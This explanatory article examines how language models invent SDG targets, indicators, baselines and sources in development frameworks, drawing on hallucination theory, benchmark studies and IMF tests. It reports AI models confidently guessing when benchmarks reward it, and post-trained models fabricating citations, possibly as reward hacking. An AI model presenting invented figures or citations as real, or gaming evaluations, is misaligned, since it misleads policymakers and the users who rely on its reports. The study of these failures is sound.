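# Fabricated policy content from language models: invented goals, targets, indicators and sources in development frameworks

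## What goals, targets and indicators are, and what it means to invent one

A development framework is a document in which a government or an international body sets out what it wants to achieve over a period of years and how it will measure progress. Most are tables, with broad aims at the top, specific results below them, and a measure, a starting value and a source beside each result. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft such a table in minutes. Some of what they write looks official but has no basis: a target that no body adopted, an indicator number missing from the official list, a starting value nobody measured, or a study nobody wrote. Fabricated content is material that appears to be existing or established but has no source, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

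Readers need to know what a real framework consists of to see what is false in a draft. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which the 193 member states of the United Nations adopted in 2015 with an end date of 2030, are among the best documented frameworks. Governments and aid agencies copy SDG codes and wording into their own plans, so an invented SDG item is probably the easiest to mistake for a real one.

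### The structure of the SDG framework

A goal is a broad aim. Goal 3, for instance, is to "ensure healthy lives and promote well-being for all at all ages". Each goal has targets, which are specific results, often with a level and a date. Each target has indicators, which are the defined measures that statisticians use to track progress towards it. Target 3.1 is the first target of Goal 3, and indicator 3.1.2 is the second indicator of that target. Some targets have a letter in place of the second number, such as 3.a on tobacco control. Most of these concern the means of achieving the goal, such as funding, research and training.

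Diplomats negotiated the 17 goals and 169 targets. The Inter-agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), a group of national statistical offices that the UN Statistical Commission set up in March 2015, then wrote the indicators. According to the group's *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), the statisticians had to accept the targets as negotiated, including some that were very hard to measure. Only about 30 per cent of the targets set an explicit quantitative level, as Target 3.1 does for maternal deaths. The rest, such as Target 3.5 on preventing and treating substance abuse, do not. Drafting templates often have a column for the level anyway, and for most SDG targets that column should be blank.

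The Statistical Commission agreed on the indicator list in March 2017, and the General Assembly adopted it on 6 July of that year. Behind each indicator stands at least one custodian agency, an international organisation that develops the method, compiles comparable data from countries, validates estimates with them and produces the global figures. A metadata file holds the definition. In the World Health Organization's *Indicator 3.1.1*, the custodian is the WHO itself and the definition of the maternal mortality ratio comes down to a short formula:

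maternal mortality ratio = (maternal deaths in a period ÷ live births in the same period) × 100,000

The maternal mortality rate divides maternal deaths by the number of women of reproductive age, so it is much smaller than the maternal mortality ratio, which divides them by live births. UNICEF and the WHO are joint custodians of indicator 3.1.2, on skilled care at birth, according to the national copy of the metadata in NSO Malta's *Indicator 3.1.2* (2026).

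The number of indicators depends on the date and on whether repeats are counted. The UN Statistics Division's web page for the *Global indicator framework for the Sustainable Development Goals* currently lists 251 entries but only 234 unique indicators, because nine indicators appear under two targets and four appear under three. In December 2019 there were 232 unique indicators, and the 2020 review then made 36 major changes. *Fantasy indicators are masking the real problems in achieving the SDGs*, from the University of Leeds, gives 247, which matches neither current count and probably comes from an earlier edition of the list. An odd total in a document is therefore weak evidence of fabrication, since it more often means that the figure is old.

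The indicators follow a yearly revision cycle, with fuller reviews in 2020 and 2025. Members of the IAEG-SDGs and custodian agencies propose refinements, the group agrees on a list, and the Statistical Commission decides on it at its annual session. In the United Nations' *Joint report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal* (2025), the group proposed four refinements, which have been in the official list since March 2026. One made a tiny change to the age range of children covered by indicator 2.2.4, on diet, from 6 to 23.9 months to 6 to 23 months. Another changed what indicator 13.2.1 counts, from countries with national climate plans and strategies of several named types to countries with reports under the Paris Agreement. The group also reviewed revised metadata for seven indicators during 2025, including 3.1.1, so an indicator's definition can change while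 its name stays the same.

The wording of a target does not change when its indicators are updated. In the edition of the United Nations' *Global indicator framework for the Sustainable Development Goals* issued after the 2025 review, target 1.1 still describes extreme poverty as living on less than $1.25 a day. The statistical annex to the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) uses a poverty line of $3.00 a day for indicator 1.1.1. Both figures are correct, and a draft that changes the target's figure to $3.00 misquotes the target.

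An official indicator may also have no data. In October 2025 the UN's global database had figures for 232 of the 234 indicators. The two without data were 5.2.2, on sexual violence by someone other than a partner, and 11.c.1. Any world baseline for 11.c.1 attributed to the database that month could not have come from it.

### Language models, hallucination and retrieval

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a passage. It writes by repeating that prediction. What it learned about the SDGs is stored in numerical settings adjusted during training, which contain no copy of the official list for it to look up. It can therefore produce a sentence in perfect UN style about an indicator that has never existed.

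Hallucination is the usual technical word for false or unsupported model output stated as fact. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) surveys the research and separates intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source document, from extrinsic hallucination, which adds something the source does not contain. If a user gives a model the official indicator list and asks for a summary, calling 3.1.2 the maternal mortality ratio would be an intrinsic hallucination, and adding a 3.1.3 would be an extrinsic one. Extrinsic additions are sometimes true, since a model may supply a correct figure that was not in the document. The class closest to fabricated policy content is what the survey calls factual fabrication, which covers claims that nobody can verify against real-world information, such as a claim about the first person to travel to Mars. The survey covers translation,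 summarising, question answering and dialogue, so applying its classes to indicators is an analogy. Neither the survey nor the UN documents measured how often models invent goals, targets or indicators.

Retrieval means fetching documents or data for the model to use, so that it does not answer from training alone. A drafting tool with retrieval might search the UN website, add the official list to the model's input and have the model write from that. Alansari and Luqman count retrieval among the main remedies for hallucination but conclude that no single approach removes it completely. A draft can also be out of date even though the model invented nothing. For example, a tool that fetches the list issued after the 2025 review will copy wording that the Statistical Commission has since replaced. A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks adequate support, and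 in a framework table this would leave an empty cell.

### Kinds of error

Errors in a draft differ in which part is false. The faulty examples below are made up for illustration, and the correct versions come from the UN documents.

The simplest kind of invention is an item that does not exist. For example, "SDG target 3.10: by 2030, ensure universal access to digital health records" has the form of a real target, but Goal 3's numbered targets end at 3.9 and its lettered targets run from 3.a to 3.d.

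A real item may appear with the wrong number or wording. Neonatal mortality is indicator 3.2.2, so a draft that lists it as 3.2.1 gives it the code for under-five mortality. A few words can also change the commitment. Target 3.1 sets a global level, so "fewer than 70 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in every country" is a promise that member states did not make when they adopted the target.

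National statistics offices are free to depart from the UN text. INE's *Metadata Sub-indicator 3.1.1.1. Maternal mortality rate*, a page from Spain's statistics office, uses a four-part code, which the UN list does not, and the word "rate" for a figure that the office calculates per 100,000 births. A draft that cited 3.1.1.1 as an entry in the UN list would contain a misattribution, which means assigning a real item, figure or finding to the wrong source or body.

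Superseded items were once correct. Indicator 3.8.2 used to cover people with "large household expenditures on health" relative to their household's total spending or income. Since March 2026 it has covered people whose out-of-pocket health spending exceeds 40 per cent of the household's discretionary budget. These are different measures, so a baseline calculated under the old wording cannot be used unchanged with the new one.

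Sometimes a model gets the code and wording right but invents the baseline or target level. This would be hard to spot for indicator 3.3.4, which is named hepatitis B incidence per 100,000 population. Under that name, the United Nations annex gives the share of children under five who carry a marker of hepatitis B infection, which was 0.8 per cent worldwide in 2015. An invented "baseline: 112 new cases per 100,000 (UN, 2015)" would fit the name better than the real data do. Models tend to invent levels where the negotiators set no number, as in "target 3.5: treatment coverage of 60 per cent by 2030".

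A draft may cite a report or dataset that does not exist, often under the name of an organisation that publishes similar things. It may also cite a real source that does not support the claim. For example, *Trends in maternal mortality 2000 to 2023*, by the WHO and partner agencies, estimates the global maternal mortality ratio for 2023 at 197. A draft that cites it for a ratio of 150 in that year attributes a false figure to a real source.

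Superseded and misnumbered items are errors but not fabrications, because they come from a real source. A study that counts them as invented will overstate the amount of fabrication. The distinction is not sharp, however, because a target can be reworded so much that it is no longer one that anyone adopted.

### A constructed row on maternal health

The row below is a constructed example that puts real and false content side by side. The world figures for the two official indicators come from the United Nations annex, which takes them from the WHO-led mortality estimates and a joint UNICEF and WHO database on births. Indicator 3.1.3, its figures and its source are made up.

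Goal 3, target 3.1 (wording shortened): by 2030, a global maternal mortality ratio of "less than 70 per 100,000 live births".

| Indicator | Baseline (world, 2015) | Level for 2030 | Source cited | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1.1 Maternal mortality ratio | 228 per 100,000 live births | Below 70 | WHO and partners, *Trends in maternal mortality 2000 to 2023* | Real |
| 3.1.2 Proportion of births attended by skilled health personnel | 79.5% | None in the official list | UNICEF and WHO joint database, 2025 | Real |
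| 3.1.3 Proportion of maternal deaths reviewed by a facility committee within 30 days | 41.6% | 90% | WHO and UNFPA, *Global Survey of Maternal Death Review Practice*, 2016 | Made up |

The target and the first two indicators match the United Nations list, and the refinements of March 2026 did not change them. Target 3.1 can also be traced to a strategy on ending preventable maternal mortality that the WHO and its partners released in 2015, according to a WHO account reproduced by Our World in Data. The list gives no baselines, but 2015 is a natural starting year because the member states adopted the goals then. The figure of 228 is an estimate with a range of 211 to 248, and the agencies recalculate past years in each new round, so an older document may legitimately give a different figure for 2015.

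After 3.1.2, the next entry in the official list is target 3.2. Everything in the third line is therefore false as a statement about the SDGs, including the survey's title, yet each part is plausible. The number is the next in sequence, and other health targets have three or more indicators (3.9 has three and 3.3 has five). Official indicators often begin with "Proportion of". Hospitals in many countries review maternal deaths, so a group of statisticians might have chosen the subject. The baseline has one decimal place, like the 79.5 above it, and its value is unsurprising. UNFPA, the UN's population fund, helps produce the maternal mortality estimates, and a reader would expect a survey of 2015 to come out in about 2016.

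Someone who knows the framework is most likely to question the 90 per cent, because the SDGs set levels in the targets rather than the indicators, and target 3.1 sets only one, for the mortality ratio. But if a plan has a cell for a level on every line, a filled cell beside 3.1.3 makes the empty cell beside 3.1.2 look like an omission.

### Proposals, national items and poor measures

If the third line were relabelled "proposed indicator" and its baseline and citation were deleted, nothing in it would be false. It would be a proposal, meaning a new goal, target or indicator openly presented as new. A ministry may well ask a model for ten possible indicators of maternal care, and a model that invents ten has done what the ministry asked. The problem starts when the model, or a person using its text, presents those indicators as adopted or measured. Human experts also invent indicators as proposals.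 In early 2015, before there was an official list, 70 national statistical offices assessed 304 provisional indicators that experts from international agencies had put forward.

Alansari and Luqman make a related distinction between creativity, which they describe as deliberate and goal-driven, and hallucination, which is typically unintended. Intention is a less useful test for a framework, because someone reading the finished table cannot see what the user asked for. They can see only whether the word "proposed" is there, and that word can be lost when one office copies another's table. A proposal can also have fabricated parts. For example, "Proposed indicator: maternal deaths reviewed within 30 days; baseline 41.6 per cent" correctly labels the indicator as proposed but presents an invented baseline as a real measurement.

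Whether an item exists also depends on whose list is meant. The General Assembly's resolution makes member states responsible for developing regional and national indicators alongside the global ones. If a government adopted death reviews as its own indicator 3.1.3, the code would be real in that country's framework but still absent from the UN's. The official list is the version adopted by the body with authority over that framework. If a draft mixes global and national items without naming the body, readers cannot tell a legitimate addition from an invented one.

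An indicator's official status does not show that it is a good measure. Anna Mdee, writing for the University of Leeds, criticizes indicator 6.5.1, which reduces a country's management of its water resources to a score between 0 and 100, as a "fantasy" metric. Mdee's team studied the reporting in Colombia, Ethiopia, India, Malaysia and the United Kingdom and concluded that the score conceals the local politics of water and biases in the underlying surveys. The United Kingdom's score is close to perfect, which Mdee finds hard to reconcile with the country's contaminated rivers and ageing pipes. The criticism may well be right, but indicator 6.5.1 is still on the official list, so citing it correctly is not fabrication.

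## Why language models produce policy items that do not exist

The official SDG list has only two indicators for target 3.1, numbered 3.1.1 and 3.1.2. Many web pages reproduce the list, yet a language model can still add a 3.1.3. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest explanation of such errors, a statistical one. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech.

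Developers train language models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict words, which produces a base model. In the second, post-training, they turn it into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that people or grading programs prefer. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable for a base model, and that post-training leaves many of them in place because the standard tests reward guessing.

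The paper uses birthdays as its running example. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper includes no tests on goals, targets or indicators.

### Writing valid text and judging it

Language models repeat some of the errors in their training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model would still produce some errors even if that text had none. Their proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is in a sense harder, because a model that writes only valid statements must in effect reject all the invalid ones.

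The judging task is a yes-or-no test. Half of its statements come from the training text, and the other half are a random selection from all the plausible false statements. Any language model can act as the judge, since it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above a threshold, the verdict is "valid". The threshold is 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. In its simplest form, without prompts, the result is:

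error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The misjudgement rate is the share of test statements that fall on the wrong side of the threshold. V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is tiny when false statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ (delta), measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text.

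A model can misjudge a statement by accepting a false one or rejecting a valid one. It accepts a false statement when it gives it a probability above 1/E. That statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so accepting it adds at least twice as much to the model's false output as to its misjudgements. When the model rejects valid statements, some of the training text consists of statements to which it gives a probability of at most 1/E. If the model is well calibrated, such low-probability statements make up about the same share of its own output. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of its output in this range, because there are V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest of the output in this range is false. If a model misjudges 10 per cent of the test, and both V/E and the calibration error are small, at least about 20 per cent of its output will be false, and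 the true share may be much higher.

Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small in base models. Pretraining minimises a penalty for giving low probability to text that occurs. If δ were large, scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down together would reduce the penalty, so training would not have reached its minimum. They also reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

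Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Invented indicators are harder to tell from real ones. The SDG list includes "Proportion of births attended by skilled health personnel" but not "Proportion of maternal deaths reviewed by a facility committee within 30 days". Nothing in their grammar or style distinguishes the two, so a model can tell which is real only by remembering the list.

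### Facts that appear once in the training text

The best-known part of the theory concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern and which a model can learn only by meeting them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved a version without prompts or abstention. In the 2025 version, every question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and unrelated to the answers to other questions. A model may also reply "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

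error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the singleton rate to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the examples collected so far appear only once, about a fifth of the next examples will be new. A model has no information about an arbitrary fact that is missing from its training text, so any answer it gives is a guess.

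Suppose a training text states baseline values 1,000 times, each time for one indicator in one country. In this text, 200 baselines appear only once and another 100 appear eight times each. The singleton rate is therefore 200/1,000, or 20 per cent. On the usual informal reading, a base model will get at least 20 per cent of baselines wrong. Kalai and colleagues give the same reading for birthdays.

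The full formula is weaker for a collection this small. If baselines are percentages with one decimal place, there are 1,001 possible values and 1,000 wrong ones, so 2/E is 0.002. The sample-size correction depends on N:

| Mentions of baselines (N) | Baselines mentioned once | Sample-size correction | Lower bound on the error rate, if δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 2.42 | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
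| 1 million | 200,000 | 0.118 | 8.0% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 0.015 | 18.3% |

The 20 per cent figure is a reasonable estimate with 1,000 mentions, but not a guarantee. It is nearly exact with 100 million, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that some well-calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20.1 per cent.

The denominator in the example is the number of mentions, not the number of different baselines. If there were 1,000 different baselines and 800 of them appeared ten times each, the 200 that appeared once would make up 200 of 8,200 mentions, or 2.4 per cent. In the proof, the best model memorises everything it has seen even once, including these 200, so its errors fall on baselines it has never seen. The share of one-offs only gives a rough estimate of how common those unseen baselines are.

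The bound also assumes that users ask about baselines as often as the training text mentions them, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that the text is free of errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the text is faulty or allows several ways of writing an answer. The bound further assumes that baselines follow no pattern, which is the assumption that fits them worst. A country's figure for 2015 is usually close to its figure for 2014, so a model can often guess a number near the correct one. But if the survey found 79.5, a guess of 78.8 is still wrong, even though it looks just as official.

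Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, study this middle ground between arbitrary facts and facts that follow from a rule. Their theory defines a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not establish as true or false. If statements from the frontier have on average a one-in-four chance of being true, a model that draws on them will produce three false statements for every true one. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory on chemical formulas and DNA sequences and counted correct discoveries, so their experiments do not measure hallucination. For evidence on hallucination, they cite simulations by Miao and Kearns, in which hallucination varied with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, as the theorem predicts.

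### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues think the field's tests discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining earns none. They prove that under such scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's confidence.

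They then examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to an answer that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations, so a confident invention may still score higher than an honest refusal. Human raters may also encourage invention. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference.

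OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The models differ in other ways besides how often they abstain, so the table illustrates the scoring problem but is not evidence that scoring caused the difference.

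Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each test question state a confidence target, t, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is then p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is above 0.9. They want this scoring in the main benchmarks as well as in special hallucination tests, which developers can ignore. Some benchmarks now take abstention into account in their scoring, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) names AA-Omniscience and FACTS as examples. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds abstention into the training reward, with the acceptable level of risk as an adjustable input.

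*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports the most direct test of what post-training does. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models, including base models and the assistants developers had made from them, and measured how often an answer contained at least one citation that was invented or did not support the claim. On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated rate of such answers rose from 4.8 per cent for base models to 56.7 per cent at the last stage of post-training. Part of the rise is due to base models rarely citing anything, with one giving a citation in only 5.3 per cent of its answers.

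Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information on whether the works existed. It preferred the post-trained models' output 86 per cent of the time, mainly because that output had more citations. An evaluator who counts sources without checking them would therefore reward fabrication. The study does not establish that real training rewards did so, because it never varied the reward. Naboulsi had also predicted a steeper rise on the obscure questions than on the easy ones and did not find it. Naboulsi answers the question in the study's title with "possibly, but not proven", since the models could have produced the same results simply by following instructions.

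### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which nobody uses to draft a framework. A program that answered from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, so δ would be large and the lower bound would disappear. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for ChatGPT or Claude, whose rates depend on how well post-training has taught them to abstain.

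*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) sets out a proof by Xu and colleagues that every computable model must hallucinate. For any such model, the proof constructs a set of correct answers that contradicts the model's output on at least one question. But it allows only one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" would normally count as a hallucination too. This is the wrong definition for a framework table, because an empty baseline cell is not a false baseline. OpenAI offers a more useful view here, arguing that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

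Other kinds of bad calibration, in which the model does not abstain more, would take it outside the theorem but would not stop it hallucinating, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training text. Assuming, as the earlier theory does, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, they prove that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, calibrated or not, and that more training data alone will not stop it. Their definition of a fact is crude, since anything that the source of the documents could not have produced counts as a hallucination. But it fits an official list rather well, because any entry outside the list is false as a statement about the list. A model that only repeats entries it has seen is safe but cannot propose new ones.

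Abstention helps only if a model can identify when to abstain. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) tested six small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The average probability that a model gave to the words of its own answer predicted fairly well whether the answer was right. When a right answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the right one had the higher average probability 73 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Training the models to abstain on questions where this probability was low reduced hallucination, with about seven useful abstentions for each one that replaced a correct answer.

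Telling a model to abstain also works to some extent. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this on older OpenAI models with 50 questions. The instruction eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both then declined 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered. A few needless gaps are probably acceptable to a drafter, because it is easier to fill a visible gap than to find an invented number.

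### Familiar names and missing facts

The statistical theory treats a model as a black box. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined the internal workings of one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traced features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, and found that the model declined to answer by default. When a prompt contained a name the model recognised, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features became active and suppressed the refusal.

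A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about its owner. The name of Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, is familiar enough to activate the known-entity features. These may then suppress the refusal even though the model lacks the fact requested, so it produces a plausible answer instead. The researchers offer this as an explanation of some hallucinations, not all.

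Other work supports this mechanism. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study in which Ferrando and colleagues found matching features in a small open model from Google. Researchers can strengthen or weaken such features to make a model refuse questions about things it has learned or invent details about things it has not. However, the features don't depend only on what the model has learned. In later work on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, "I don't know" features became more active when the model played a child, even though it had learned the answer.

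Names of countries and agencies may well work the same way. Tuvalu and UNFPA are familiar names, but the share of births in Tuvalu attended by skilled health personnel in a given year may appear in only a few survey reports. If the country's name is enough to suppress the refusal, the model will supply a figure. None of these studies tested indicators or baselines, so this is an inference.

### Numbering, templates and thin data

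The next indicator code in a sequence is predictable, since 3.1.3 comes after 3.1.2 just as 3.3.3 comes after 3.3.2. But where the numbering stops is arbitrary, because it depends on what the statisticians agreed. A model can therefore generate a code in the correct form that does not exist. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 that was active in ordinary sums, but also when the model worked out the years of citations and filled in spreadsheet values. This hints that such pattern-following is general. It may also extend lists of indicators past their end, but this is a guess.

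Under this theory, models should invent fewer codes for the SDGs than for obscure frameworks. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts that appear often in the training text, and governments and agencies have copied the SDG list many times. A district health plan or a small ministry's results framework, however, may exist in only one PDF. If the training text didn't include that PDF, a model can only draw on the general form it learned from similar plans.

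Stock phrasing makes indicators easy to invent. Official indicators reuse a small set of openings, such as "Proportion of" and "Number of countries with", followed by a population and a service. A model can combine these parts into far more indicators than any body has adopted, and most of the combinations are fluent and sensible. This follows from the argument about judging validity, although its authors did not apply it to indicators.

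Templates add another pressure to invent content. A typical results table has columns for the baseline, the target level and the source, and each empty cell is in effect a request for a value. Some experimental evidence supports this, but only for sources. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 34 to 74 per cent. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also asked for answers of similar length without mentioning sources. The rate was 28 points lower than when the prompt asked for citations, so length does not explain most of the effect. A "Source" column is a request for a citation on every line. A "Baseline" column may work in the same way, but the experiment did not test requests for numbers.

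The same study suggests a partial remedy. When the prompt said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, under a third of answers contained any citation, compared with about two-thirds under the other prompts. A template that accepts "no official value" as an entry similarly lets the model avoid inventing a value. Many templates don't accept it, because the office returns incomplete tables to the drafter and so treats an empty cell as a failure, just as the benchmarks treat "I don't know".

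Small error rates also add up over a table. With 40 cells and a 5 per cent chance of error in each, the chance of at least one error is 87 per cent if the errors are independent.

Old versions of a list cause a different problem, because the training text contains several editions of the SDG indicators, along with drafts and national adaptations. The theorem assumes one correct answer per question, but the old and new definitions of indicator 3.8.2 were each correct in their time. Alansari and Luqman list conflicting training data and confusion between similar entities among the causes of factual contradictions. In policy frameworks, these causes would produce superseded items more often than pure inventions, along with hybrids such as an old baseline under new wording. A model trained before March 2026 cannot have learned the current wording of 3.8.2.

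Thin coverage of small countries is the closest match to the theorem. Their baselines are likely to appear once in the training text or never, while the figures for India or Brazil recur in many reports. Invented baselines should therefore be most common for the countries with the fewest published statistics, which are often those where a reviewer will find it hardest to check them. This prediction needs to be tested separately because the theory it draws on is about birthdays.

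### Why retrieval lowers the risk without removing it

If a drafting tool retrieves the official list, the model can copy the figure in target 3.1 instead of recalling it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination. They add that their scoring argument still applies to a model with search, because a test that gives no credit for abstention still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing convincing. Naboulsi cites work by Magesh and colleagues that put fabrication rates in commercial legal research tools at 17 to 33 per cent, even though these tools search a database of cases before answering.

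Some failures begin when a tool retrieves the wrong document. A search for "indicator 3.1.1" may return the current UN list, an outdated edition or a national list that uses similar codes. Alansari and Luqman warn that retrieved sources may conflict. A vague request makes the right document harder to identify. If a user asks for "the maternal mortality target" without saying whose, a tool may accurately quote the global target in a plan that needed the national one. Kalai and colleagues exclude such misunderstandings from their definition of error because nobody can detect them from the request and answer alone.

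A tool can also find the right document but take a figure from the wrong cell. Statistical annexes have long rows of similar numbers under columns for years and regions, so a figure from the next row or column looks plausible. This misattribution is harder to notice than an invented figure because the cited table is real and contains the number. Supplying the source document can even reduce accuracy, as it did in at least one test on official figures.

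The remaining failures occur where the document has nothing to copy. A tool that correctly searched the UN database for indicator 11.c.1 in October 2025 would have found nothing. If the template still has a baseline cell for that line, the model has to leave it blank or fill it from memory, which brings back the problem of unseen facts. The draft may then be harder to check than one written without retrieval, because the invented value appears among copied ones and may carry the same citation. Alansari and Luqman report that hallucination is less common when a model selects from a fixed set of options than when it writes freely. Making the model pick codes from the official list could therefore prevent invented codes, but it would not supply the missing baseline.

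## Tests of models on official figures and framework content

In a test by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), giving chatbots the source document lowered their accuracy. Like most controlled tests in this area, it measured whether chatbots could reproduce official figures. A framework's baseline column consists of such figures, so these tests are good evidence on invented baselines, but much weaker evidence on invented targets and indicators.

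### One request, entered 25 times

In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth rates from 2018 to 2025 for the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, using figures from the latest *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's main forecasting publication. They entered the prompt ten times in one conversation, once in each of ten separate conversations, and five times in a conversation with a copy of the publication loaded. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, quotes the prompt and the results.

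| Condition | Entries | Correct | Correct figures in an average table of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 10 | 34% | About 19 |
| Separate conversations | 10 | 17% | 9 or 10 |
| One conversation with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% | About 8 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the researchers scored each figure separately, with seven countries and eight years making 56 figures. They are very unlikely to have scored whole tables as right or wrong, because scores for ten tables could only be multiples of 10 per cent, and scores for five tables multiples of 20.

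All three rates are poor for a request with a published answer, and the lower two are not far above educated guessing. A model that picked at random among the one-decimal figures within half a percentage point of the true growth rate would be right one time in 11, or 9 per cent.

Kroese (2025), in *Instilling Trust through Statistics*, wrote that leading models consistently failed to produce such a table even when given the source, and that most of their numbers were close but incorrect. Kroese, the IMF's chief statistician, considers such errors arguably more dangerous than wildly wrong numbers because they are harder to notice. In an earlier IMF demonstration, shown in the slides for Tebrake (2025), *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, a chatbot gave a figure of 117.1 for government debt, while the *World Economic Outlook* of October 2024 had 123.256 for gross debt and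 97.594 for net debt. The chatbot's figure was 5 per cent below the gross figure, close enough that someone who knew roughly how indebted the country was would probably have accepted it.

This test shows that the failure is common for the one prompt it used, and that having the right document in the conversation did not prevent it. The test cannot reliably rank the three conditions, because a model can see its earlier answers in a conversation and may repeatedly copy one good or bad table. The ten entries in a single conversation, and the five with the publication loaded, are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials. The gap between 17 and 14 per cent is also small, at less than two figures per table.

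Some of the wrong figures may also have come from earlier editions. The IMF revises past growth rates, and the 2025 column was still a forecast when Kroese described the problem in December 2025. A model that accurately reproduced an earlier edition would have been marked wrong for figures that the IMF had published. The percentage of correct answers does not distinguish these superseded figures from fabricated ones. This explanation is weaker for the tables that ChatGPT produced with the current edition loaded.

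The test was easy in one respect, because the G7 countries' statistics are among the most widely reported in the world. Nobody appears to have repeated it on a 2026 model. The IMF responded by building StatGPT, in which the model writes a database query and the database supplies the figure.

### Growth in 1973

Another small test gives a full set of answers from several chatbots, so the errors themselves are visible. For the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), two data scientists asked chatbots and search tools for the quarterly percentage change in the United Kingdom's GDP in 1973. They chose a year before the web existed because they expected few sites to have the answer. They ran the test on 4 and 5 June 2025 and took the figures of the Office for National Statistics (ONS) as correct. These are some of the answers:

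| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first run | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Copilot, second run | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT, first run | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama without search, first run | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

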